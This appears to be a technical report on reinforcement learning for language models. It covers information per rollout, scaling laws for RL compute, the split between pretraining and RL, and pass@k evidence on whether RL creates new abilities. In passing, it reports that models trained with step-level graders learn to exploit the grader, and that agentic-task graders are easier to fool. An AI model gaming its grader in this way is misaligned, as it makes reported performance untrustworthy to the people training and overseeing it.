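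A reader commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast post that Patel's formulas ignore the number of possible answers. When there are only two, learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer, so both methods must give the same information, yet the formulas give different amounts. The objection is correct, because Patel compares the surprise of one particular answer with an average over passing and failing. The flaw makes little difference for text, where a wrong guess rules out only one of thousands of candidates.

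The bound does hold when a task is pure memorisation. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 small training runs in which a model had to learn a random value. The number of attempts needed grew in proportion to the number of possible values when the model learned from pass-or-fail scores, but did not depend on it with supervised learning.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* provides evidence from more realistic training. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on of adjustable size. Thinking Machines, an AI company, ran RL on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible add-on for its 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters, easily enough to store that much, and it reached the same accuracy as training the whole model. In supervised training,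 small add-ons fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. These results are what we would expect if RL puts few bits into a model. But a small add-on would also be enough if the model needed only a small change to do well, however many bits the training signal carried.

### What a bit is worth

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts gave it at most 5.3 million bits (0.7 megabytes) about whether its answers were correct, plus a little from a separate score for format. Assuming 3 bits per token, the pretraining of its base model supplied about 44 trillion bits, 8 million times as many. Yet its AIME score rose fivefold during reinforcement learning. A bit about success on a task can improve performance on that task far more than a bit about text.

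Part of the reason is that much of the information in text is useless. Ord's example is the exact wording of a hastily written comment on a discussion board. Patel's is the ending of "Bob's favorite color is", which no model can learn to predict in general. The 3 bits per token include a lot of this unpredictable information, so they overstate what pretraining can teach by an unknown amount.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), by Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, compares RL with training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts token by token. Imitation gives a signal on every token, so by the count of bits it should easily beat RL on the same rollouts, but according to Millidge it does worse. Millidge's explanation is that most tokens in a successful rollout had little to do with its success, and learning to predict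 them all drowns out the few changes that matter. The RL score contains only one bit, but that bit is about what the lab wants to improve.

Millidge calls this speculative and cites no experiment for the comparison. RL scores are also noisy, since a single score doesn't show which of the rollout's tokens were responsible for it. Imitation can also work better than RL when the rollouts come from a better model. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Why is AI still scaling?* (2026) argues that supervised training on a larger model's reasoning gives better results than RL on the same base model. This is compatible with Millidge's claim, because a larger model's reasoning can contain steps that the smaller one would never have found.

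Concentrating the signal on one kind of task may limit how much a model improves at others. Ord's best guess is that RL's low information efficiency makes a model improve less at tasks it doesn't train on, without limiting how good it gets at the ones it does. Millidge similarly expects large gains on the rewarded tasks and little change, or slight losses, elsewhere. Experiments are needed to determine how large this effect is.

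The bound still applies even though RL's bits are worth more. Millidge accepts that RL could not teach a model language from scratch, because that would take far too many bits. RL works when the model is already close to the desired behaviour, and labs now put much effort into getting it there through mid-training, an intermediate stage of next-token prediction on data that resembles the RL tasks. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge said a mid-trained model is 80% of the way to the final RL model, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a September 2026 discussion hosted by Patel. If that is typical, some of the improvement people credit to RL comes from mid-training, where the model learns from every token.

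### Getting more signal from each rollout

A lab can keep the success rate near one half by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty and replacing them as the model improves. This matters a lot when the success rate would otherwise be very low. In groups of 16 rollouts, as DeepSeek used, a task with a success rate of 0.01 produces no successes 85% of the time, which wastes the whole group. Raising the success rate from 0.01 to 0.5 increases the information per rollout twelvefold. The rate need not be exactly one half, since any rate between 0.1 and 0.9 gives at least 0.47 bits per rollout. Patel points out that self-play, in which a game-playing system trains against a copy of itself, keeps the success rate near one half automatically.

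However, a curriculum doesn't make rollouts shorter, and going from 10,000 to a million tokens multiplies the compute needed per bit by 100 at any success rate. Shorter tasks would avoid this, but the model may already be good at them, and at p = 0.99 a rollout gives just 0.08 bits, the same as at 0.01. Ord notes that this makes it especially hard to train for reliability, because many practical uses need success rates above 99%, and a model may have to train on tasks it can already do to reach them.

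Partial credit gives a model only limited extra information. A grader with ten equally likely scores gives 3.3 bits, compared with at most 1 bit from a pass/fail grade. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

Scoring each step could help much more. If a grader could reliably judge 100 separate steps in a million-token rollout, the model might learn up to 100 bits from that rollout, which would bring the compute per bit back to that of a 10,000-token rollout with one score. But DeepSeek tried using a model to grade intermediate steps and reported that steps are hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and that the trained model learns to exploit the grader. Step scoring may suit software work better, because a program can test many parts of a project separately.

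Another option is a value function, a network that predicts the score, like the one in PPO. If it gave good estimates partway through a rollout, the lab could stop hopeless attempts early or credit the steps that raised the chance of success. Millidge reports that value functions have done worse than GRPO-style methods for language models, though this may not hold for labs that use their own variants of PPO.

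Reusing successful rollouts as training data saves compute because other models can learn from them without repeating the search, but it creates no new information about the task. At a success rate of p = 0.01, a lab generates 100 rollouts on average to find one success. Identifying that rollout as a success provides 6.6 bits, or 0.066 bits per rollout generated, which is within the limit of 0.08.

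Labs now do this on a large scale. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a recipe in which a lab first uses RL to train several specialist models, one for each field, and then combines their skills in a single student. The student writes its own rollouts, and the specialists can provide a training signal for every token. The lab still has to spend compute on the specialists' slow learning, but only once. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models among those that use this recipe.

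### Why longer tasks have not slowed progress

If models need more compute to learn each bit as tasks get longer, progress should have slowed when labs moved to longer tasks. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026), Patel asked why progress had stayed fast. He gave a second reason to expect a slowdown, which was that labs could not soon repeat the huge increases in RL compute that led to o1 and o3. None of the three winning essays, out of more than 600 entries, addressed the question, but other people did.

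Part of the answer is more compute. Ord cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of research engineering tasks models can complete doubles every seven months. If rollouts lengthen at the same rate, the information per FLOP falls about 11-fold in two years. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it rises 16-fold in that time, so the total information from RL would still grow by about half even if RL's share of compute stayed constant, and that share in fact rose steeply.

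In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* (2026), Goedecke suggests that labs also get much more out of each FLOP by fixing mistakes in their training code, and that some gains on long tasks come from traits such as persistence. A model that stops giving up halfway can complete far longer tasks without being more intelligent. Goedecke also considers the possibility that progress has slowed and nobody can tell. This is now harder to maintain, because METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly due to the company's own use of AI in research (cited in Patel, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

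Others attribute the gains to advances outside RL. 12 Grams of Carbon mainly credits better pretraining, along with better data and coding tools. Patel's own essay *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) argues that labs have mainly broadened and improved the data their models learn from, with no clear progress in how much a model learns from each example. In both explanations, the calculation still holds and other advances made up for it, much as Greenblatt expects of AI progress in general.

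Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, challenged the calculation most directly in the September discussion. As 张 reports it, a model's success rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90% during RL, and the average over many tasks then looks like steady progress. O'Neill also pointed to "horizon generalization", meaning that skills learned on shorter tasks carry over to longer ones. A lab could then train mostly on rollouts of 10,000 tokens, using a hundredth of the compute per bit, and still get a model that can work for much longer. Together with mid-training, horizon generalization is the most convincing explanation offered, because it doesn't assume that a model has to learn long tasks from long rollouts. How far skills carry over has to be tested by experiment.

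### What the bound can predict

The calculation is most reliable for predicting where RL will fail. With pass-or-fail scores, a model that almost never succeeds at a task will learn almost nothing from it, however many chips the lab adds. The lab first has to raise the success rate through pretraining, mid-training or easier tasks.

It is much less informative about returns to scale. Suppose a bit from RL always took a million times as much compute as one from pretraining. A tenfold larger RL run would still yield ten times as many bits. Returns would diminish only if the compute needed per bit rose as labs scaled up, and longer tasks are the clearest reason why it might. According to an older argument, explained in a note in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, updates also become noisier as tasks get longer, and averaging out the noise takes proportionally more samples. If each rollout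 is 100 times as long and the lab needs 100 times as many, compute rises 10,000-fold. Step-level scores and skills that carry over from shorter tasks would both reduce that figure, perhaps greatly.

Labs have kept putting compute into RL even though it yields little information per unit of compute. Lambert writes that RL now uses more compute than pretraining on balance, which is above the range that earlier disclosures suggested. He gives the example of Reflection's model Beam, whose RL run took at least 1.7 times as many chip-hours as its pretraining and produced more than 100 million rollouts. If each rollout is scored only pass or fail, 100 million rollouts give at most 12.5 megabytes of information.

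The formula does not convert bits into performance, so it cannot be used to calculate how much such a run improves a model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord tried to estimate the returns separately, using OpenAI's charts, and found that RL compute typically had to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Training the same model with different amounts of RL and comparing the results would measure the returns more directly.

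## Controlled experiments on how performance rises with reinforcement learning compute

Khatri and colleagues, working mostly at Meta, measured how performance rises with reinforcement learning compute by training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training. Their experiments used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most runs took up to 16,000 chip-hours, and the largest took 100,000, about as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run but on faster chips.

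### The S-shaped law

Their S-shaped curve of pass rate against the logarithm of compute gave more stable fits than the power law that researchers normally use for pretraining. The formula is

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R is the pass rate after C chip-hours of RL, and R_0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling on the pass rate, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

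A hypothetical run starts at a pass rate of 0.2, with A = 0.6, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 chip-hours. After 10,000 chip-hours, the pass rate is 0.2 + 0.4/2, or 0.40. Increasing compute tenfold to 100,000 chip-hours raises it by about 16 percentage points, to 0.2 + 0.4/1.1, or 0.564. Another tenfold increase, to a million chip-hours, adds only about 3 points, bringing the pass rate to 0.596.

Under a log-linear law, the pass rate rises by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in compute. This law must eventually fail because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Under a power law, in the form used for RL, the failure rate falls by the same proportion with every tenfold increase, so the pass rate approaches 100% without reaching it. The table extends the invented run under both laws and the S-shaped curve, with the two laws chosen to match the curve at 1,000 and 10,000 chip-hours.

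| Chip-hours | S-shaped | Log-linear | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 1 million | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 10 million | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 100 million | 0.60 | 1.05 | 0.77 |

Between 1,000 and 100,000 chip-hours, the S-shaped and log-linear curves never differ by more than about 0.02. Measurement noise can hide a gap that small. When Khatri and colleagues ran the same training three times, the fitted ceiling varied by about 0.02 either way. Yet if a lab at 100,000 chip-hours increased its compute a hundredfold, it would gain 4 points under the S-shaped law, 18 under the power law and 33 under the log-linear law. How much the lab would gain therefore depends on a part of the curve it has not yet measured.

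Khatri and colleagues tested their law by fitting it to the early part of a run and then continuing the run. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a fit to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token, a fit to the first 16,000 chip-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Joint training on mathematics and code also gave predictable curves for both subjects. These predictions are good, but they extend compute by a factor of only two or three.

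The fitted curves were steeper than in the invented example. In one comparison, B was 2.01 for the best recipe and 1.77 for a version with an older loss function. At B = 2, compute must grow ninefold to take a model from 10% to 90% of its possible gain, compared with 81-fold at B = 1. The model therefore learned most of what it could from a fixed set of problems over roughly a tenfold increase in compute.

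### What moves the ceiling

The ceiling depends on how a lab does RL as well as on the model. Khatri and colleagues compared many versions of the training recipe, with these results:

| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Newer loss function (CISPO in place of DAPO) | Much higher | Faster |
| 32-bit precision in the model's last layer | Up from 0.52 to 0.61 | Not the main effect |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens in place of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
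| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger model (Scout) | Much higher | Passed the smaller model with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Sending each update to the generating chips at once | About the same | Much faster |
| 8 to 32 rollouts per problem, same total | About the same | About the same |

The precision change mattered because the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL uses the ratio of these probabilities, so small errors can distort the updates. CISPO and DAPO treat that ratio differently. DAPO ignores some tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote them, while CISPO limits their weight but still learns from them.

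These effects do not add up. When Khatri and colleagues started from their best recipe and reversed one choice at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. Even reverting to DAPO or to lower precision made little difference to the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model. One good choice can apparently make up for the lack of another, so a fitted ceiling applies to a whole combination of model, data and recipe.

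Some changes that look harmful in a short training run help in a long one. Longer answers and larger batches both slowed the model's progress at first but led to better performance in the end. With small batches, performance on other benchmarks stopped improving early, even while performance on the held-out problems was still rising. In a 2026 conference talk, Khatri and colleagues warned that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low performance ceiling. A lab that increases its RL compute tenfold without first improving its recipe may waste most of the added compute.

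Other researchers have had trouble telling where the ceiling is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an S-shaped law and a log-linear law both fitted the scores of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B over the full range of compute measured. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the S-shaped law to a system that learns to prove theorems partly by generating its own practice problems. Leaving out the last 30% of the data, or a random half of it, moved the fitted ceiling by only 1.1%. Even so, the paper uses its fits only to supplement the results of long runs, because nobody can observe the true ceiling.

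### Model size and repeated problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model much more widely. They used the Qwen2.5 family, which has the same architecture at sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and did 63 RL runs with GRPO on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Their measure was the share L of 500 held-out problems that the model failed, and it followed a power law:

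log L = −k × log C + E.

E sets the starting level, and k is the learning efficiency, which determines how fast failures fall as compute C grows. If k = 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining failures. The fits were very close (R² above 0.99), and those based on models of up to 32 billion parameters correctly predicted the learning efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model.

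Larger models learned more efficiently, but this efficiency, k, levelled off as size increased. Tan and colleagues describe this with k = K_max / (1 + N_0/N), where N is the number of parameters, K_max is the limit that k approaches, and N_0 is the model size at which k is half of K_max. Beyond 32 billion parameters, extra size brought little more efficiency. When compute was limited, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one, because each step takes less compute on a smaller model, so it could train for more steps. The same form of law fitted Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, although the largest reached only about 50% on the held-out problems, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen model.

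A power law has no ceiling below 100%, which seems to conflict with the S-shaped law. The conflict probably arises because Tan and colleagues fitted the stretch where performance was rising fast, and the two shapes are hard to tell apart there. Their fits are good evidence that RL improves models predictably over that stretch, but weak evidence that the improvement would continue beyond it.

The study also tested how often a lab can reuse its problems. It held the total amount of training constant and used smaller subsets of the problems, repeated more often. Up to 25 repetitions made no significant difference to the final result, but at 100 the model overfitted, meaning it learned the training problems at the expense of new ones. If this held for frontier training, a lab could train on a twenty-fifth as many tasks as a single pass would need. That would ease the limit on task supply considerably,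 but not for a lab that already repeats its tasks 25 times.

### Dividing compute within an RL run

A lab with more RL compute also has to decide whether to use it for more problems per step, more rollouts per problem or more steps. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied all three in *IsoCompute Playbook*, using about 120,000 Nvidia H200 chip-hours and three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute in rollouts.

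The experiments used an easy set of problems, which the starting model solved in 30 to 60% of attempts, and a hard set, which it solved in at most one attempt in 16. On both sets, the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. Runs with few rollouts per problem improved quickly but stopped improving sooner than runs with many. On the easy set, the best number reached 512, and using up to 2,048 brought no further gain.

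On the hard set, the best number of rollouts per problem levelled off sooner than on the easy set. Many of the extra rollouts went to problems that the model still never solved, and it learned nothing from those. Training for more steps with fewer rollouts helped more on the problems it could sometimes solve. Extra rollouts on easy problems mainly helped the model solve a problem in all four attempts, while on hard problems they helped it solve a problem in at least one of four.

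Extra rollouts also reduced interference, in which an update that improves the model on one problem makes it worse on another. After training on the easy set, the model almost never solved some of the problems in it, although before training it had solved each one in at least 30% of attempts. With more rollouts per problem, the gains were spread more evenly. Training only on very hard problems made the model much worse at easier ones. Cheng and colleagues largely prevented this by mixing in easy problems, which slightly reduced performance on the hard ones.

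Khatri and colleagues found that the number of rollouts per problem hardly mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total per step constant. They expected that larger batches might show clearer differences. Together, the two studies suggest that a single long run with constant settings understates what more compute could do. A lab would need to adjust the settings as it scales up, and it would need enough problems to avoid overfitting. When Cheng and colleagues raised the rollouts per problem from 256 to 512, their model overfitted on a set of only 500 problems but kept improving on a set of 6,000.

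*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats increasing model size and improving feedback as further ways to use a fixed RL compute budget. Its totals include the compute used by graders, which most estimates of RL compute leave out.

### Predictions over a hundredfold range

Researchers have tested RL scaling laws over a much wider range in games, where experiments take little compute because the networks are small. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, Google DeepMind, October 2026) used the shooting game Starpilot and Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. The study involved no language models, and its networks learned to play without any pretraining, so the results bear on RL in general and only indirectly on frontier labs.

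The average game score did not rise smoothly enough to predict, so Zheng and colleagues instead gave each trained network an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. They calculated the ratings by comparing the scores of every pair of networks on the same set of game levels. Elo rose log-linearly with compute, gaining 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase, so a network beats one trained with a tenth of the compute about 80% of the time. Because Elo has no maximum, this trend does not have to end, whereas a log-linear trend in pass rates must end by the time they reach 100%.

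The law was fitted to runs of 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP. At 1e18 FLOP, its predictions were off by about 40 points, too high in one game and too low in the other. At 1e19 FLOP, they were about 80 points too high in both games, which overstates the win rate by about 11 percentage points. Returns may have begun to fall off, or the predicted model size may have been a poor choice for the largest runs. The law was still useful at a hundred times the compute of the largest fitted runs. The Craftax run reached 54.0% of the maximum score, compared with a previous best of 20.6%.

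In Craftax, a larger network beat a smaller one at 1e14 FLOP, lost to it at 3e14 and beat it again at 1e15. Players must defeat enemies to open most levels, but the first dungeon is always open. The networks first learned to fight, then learned to enter the dungeon and stopped fighting because they no longer needed to. Zheng and colleagues suspect that replacing one skill with another took less capacity than adding a skill would have, so the smaller network's extra practice mattered more. Since this depends on how a particular game gives rewards, they doubt that one law can cover every RL environment.

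### Pretraining and RL together in chess

None of these studies varied how much pretraining a model had before RL, so they can't show how a lab should divide compute between the two stages. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, made it possible to study this by training small language models to play chess. They built models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, using an ordinary language model architecture but a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. Each chess move takes four tokens, one each for the piece, its starting square, its destination square and any special feature such as check.

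The models went through three stages. In pretraining, they predicted the next token in human games from the website Lichess, using up to about 52 billion tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, they imitated examples of reasoning that consisted only of chess moves. Each example listed possible continuations from a position, followed by the best one. In RL, they trained on chess puzzles with GRPO and received a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. Shen and colleagues removed every pretraining game that contained a position used in the later training or the tests.

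They ran RL on 36 pretrained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. Most runs ended before performance levelled off, so the data could not fix the ceiling of an S-shaped curve. They therefore used a log-linear law as an approximation for the middle of the curve:

pass rate = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C_RL − 20).

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the RL compute in FLOP. f(L) is the pass rate after 1e20 FLOP of RL, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

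Pretraining loss predicted performance after RL very well, and increasingly so as RL went on. The rank correlation between loss and pass rate was −0.93 at 1e16 FLOP of RL and −0.99 at 1e20. The pass rate before RL followed the loss less closely. Under the fitted coefficients, lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the expected pass rate on puzzles of medium difficulty from 0.24 to 0.43.

Models with more pretraining also gained more from RL compute. Depending on which models the fit included, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Ten times as many parameters, with the same number of tokens, added only 0.4 to 1.4 points.

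Part of this effect may come from the shape of the curve. An S-shaped curve is steepest halfway up, and it is steeper when the ceiling is further from the starting point. Shen and colleagues could estimate ceilings only for their 20-million-parameter models. These ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. A model with more pretraining could therefore gain more points per tenfold increase because it had more room to improve. On the easiest puzzles the pattern partly reversed, because the strongest models were already close to their limit and gained little.

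Shen and colleagues tested the law on runs they had left out of the fit, and its typical error was 1.9 percentage points. The law was less accurate for a model larger than any it had been fitted to. When they left out every 680-million-parameter run, the typical error for those runs was 4.8 points, about three times the error for each of the smaller sizes.

### The best share for RL

To find the best division of compute, Shen and colleagues compared models that used the same total compute but switched from pretraining to RL at different points. For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share that gave the best results rose from 5% of compute at small budgets to 32% at large ones. With little pretraining, the model was too weak to gain much from RL, so more pretraining helped more. As pretraining continued, its gains shrank and RL became the better use of additional compute.

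That increase is large partly because the model's size was fixed. A 20-million-parameter model soon stops learning much from more games, while a lab with a bigger budget would normally pretrain a bigger model. Shen and colleagues also used their law to estimate the best combination of model size, pretraining and RL at each budget. As the budget grew, RL's best share of compute rose only from about 20% (an RL ratio of about 0.25) with a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% (a ratio of about 0.39) with a 680-million-parameter model. A range of other splits would give almost the same pass rate.

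All these results are for the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. RL helped much less on pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The 20-million-parameter model still improved, but for larger models the score stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Others have found this pattern in language models, and how to interpret it is part of a wider dispute over whether RL creates new abilities. The best share of a lab's compute for RL therefore depends on whether users will want one reliable answer or can check many.

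### How RL changed the moves

In chess, Shen and colleagues calculated the probability that the models gave each legal move before and after RL, averaged over 128 samples of their reasoning. If RL only made the models more confident in the moves they already preferred, one formula that sharpens all the probabilities should describe the change. That formula fitted only moderately well, and the amount of sharpening varied widely between positions.

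On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, while the correct one stayed outside the top three. These opposite effects help explain why the success rate on a single attempt could rise without much change in pass@16, since a model that becomes more certain of a wrong move is less likely to find the right one in any of its 16 attempts.

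In this setting, RL improved the models' ability to compare options much faster than their ability to plan far ahead. After training, the models considered more alternatives at each point and proposed better moves for both sides. They were also more likely to consider the correct move and to choose the best move they had considered. They still rarely found continuations of more than five moves, which is a reason for caution about tasks that need many dependent steps.

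### The check in mathematics

To test whether the pattern extends beyond chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text. They took 14 versions from different points in pretraining, starting at 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning followed by RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Versions with lower pretraining loss again did better after RL, and their gains again grew steeper with more pretraining.

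This makes it much more likely that the link between the two stages is general. But it does not test the estimate of the best share of compute for RL, because it used only one model size and did not search for the best split. That estimate comes only from chess, where pretraining loss fell with additional tokens at more than twice the usual exponent for language.

### What a frontier lab can infer

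The most dependable lesson is that better pretraining makes RL more productive. Scout reached a higher performance ceiling than a smaller model, Tan and colleagues' larger models learned more from the same compute, and in chess, more pretraining raised both performance after RL and the gain from further RL. A lab that keeps adding RL to one base model should expect the gains to shrink, but a new base model can make them large again. This is a reason to scale pretraining and RL together, while gradually raising RL's share of compute.

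The chess study measures compute in FLOP, but labs pay for chip-hours. Under a log-linear law, 1% more RL compute brings the same gain however many chip-hours it takes. If RL runs at a fifth of pretraining's speed, a lab should use fewer FLOP for RL but spend about the same share of its budget on it. The estimate of 20 to 28% therefore applies best to RL's share of spending. At that share, RL would use 0.25 to 0.39 times as many chip-hours as pretraining, within the range of 0.1 to 1 that seems plausible for the leading models of late 2026. If the chess result carried over exactly, the labs training those models would already be near the best split between RL and pretraining and would gain little from a sudden shift towards RL.

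The chess result may not carry over exactly to frontier labs, and there are good reasons why their best share of compute for RL could be higher. The best share was still rising at the largest budgets in the chess study, where neither pretraining nor RL used more than about 1e20 FLOP, a millionth of a large frontier run. Labs also often train several models from one base, which spreads the pretraining compute across them. And the chess totals leave out the compute needed to serve users, which is lower for a small model with a lot of RL than for a larger model with the same ability.

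The size of frontier runs is a problem for the other laws too. An RL run of 2.5e25 FLOP at 5% of an H100's peak speed takes about 140 million H100-hours, roughly 500 times Khatri and colleagues' largest run, even if each of their newer chips counts as two or three H100s. Their tests support predicting the second half of a run from the first half, but not predicting a frontier run from one that a university could afford.

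The language model experiments also used only mathematics or coding problems that the model answered in a single response, mostly within 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and that a program could check exactly. Frontier labs now train heavily on agentic and multi-turn tasks, which have longer rollouts and graders that are easier to fool. Khatri and colleagues leave such tasks to future work.

Every fitted ceiling applies to a fixed set of problems, but labs keep changing theirs. Each harder set can start a new S-shaped curve from a higher level, and several such curves in a row could look like steady log-linear progress. This pattern may explain the shape of OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3. A burst of progress from RL compute alone is therefore most likely when a lab has a strong base model and many tasks that the model has only begun to learn.

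## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

RL might only make a model regularly solve tasks that it already solves occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. Or it might lead the model to solutions that it would almost never have produced before, which is called discovery. RL can take a model beyond the pretrained model's best attempts only if it can discover new solutions. Otherwise, a lab that wants further gains has to pretrain a better model.

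### What pass@k measures

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Even when p is 0.01, pass@k is 92% at k = 256, so a large k reveals abilities that a single attempt nearly always misses.

On a hypothetical test of ten problems, the base model solves two problems half the time, five in 4% of attempts, and three never. RL raises the success rate to 90% on the first two and 12% on the next five, but leaves it at zero on the last three.

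| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 24% |
| 16 | 44% | 64% |
| 256 | 70% | 70% |

Pass@1 doubles, but pass@256 stays flat because RL doesn't enable the model to solve any new problems. If RL also made the model unable to solve one of the seven problems the base model could solve, pass@256 would drop to 60%, below the base model's score. The RL model's lead grows from 12 points at k = 1 to 20 points at k = 16, then disappears by k = 256, so a lead that widens with k doesn't prove that RL enabled the model to solve new problems.

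### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models by comparing open models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six benchmarks ranging from school problems to AIME. They allowed each model up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and up to 1,024 on AIME.

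With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the RL versions solved more problems than the base models. The base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts, and then solved more than the RL versions on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems. Its RL version solved 19, and the base model had solved all of those too.

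Yue and colleagues also did their own RL runs on 2,000 competition problems and tested the model on 821 others. These are the results with GRPO:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

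In the first 150 steps, pass@1 more than doubled and pass@256 hardly changed. After that, the model began to lose the ability to solve some problems it could solve before. Overfitting probably explains part of this loss, since training for 450 steps with 128 problems per step goes through the training set 29 times, and the later gains in pass@1 were mostly on the training problems. Overfitting can't explain all of the loss, because pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%.

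Their explanation is that RL can only reinforce what the model writes, and the model mostly writes what pretraining made likely. Attempts that differ greatly from this are usually nonsense and score zero. Distillation avoids this problem because the new reasoning comes from another model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored well above its base model at every k.

Even on this sceptical reading, RL still had plenty of room to improve scores. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and the best reached a pass@1 of 28.1% on the test problems, only 30% of the way from the base model's pass@1 to its pass@256. Training the model to reliably solve every problem it can already solve at least once in 256 attempts would more than double that score.

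### Lucky guesses and short runs

A large k also makes it easier to get problems right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right within 1,024 attempts. A base model's answers vary more than those of its RL version, so it probably gains more from luck.

To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On the school-level set, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed easily guessed problems, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6, and the RL model for 4 of 6.

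These checks may have let through some flawed reasoning. One of the base model's answers that the paper presents as correct uses a valid formula but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then puts 805 where the sum should be 905, and the two errors cancel. But luck can't be the main explanation, because the same pattern appeared in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

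A more serious objection is that the runs were short. The 450-step run used about 460,000 rollouts, a twelfth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million and less than a two-hundredth of the number used for Reflection's Beam. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would eventually make a model surpass its base. When they raised the rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, performance at large k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the RL version.

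Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) tested prolonged training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles made of letters arranged in a grid. It adds that such evidence often comes from large, mixed sets of training problems, which makes it hard to tell why RL found something new. Longer training can't be enough by itself, since pass@256 fell as the GRPO run above went on. The choice of tasks probably matters too.

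### Combining known skills

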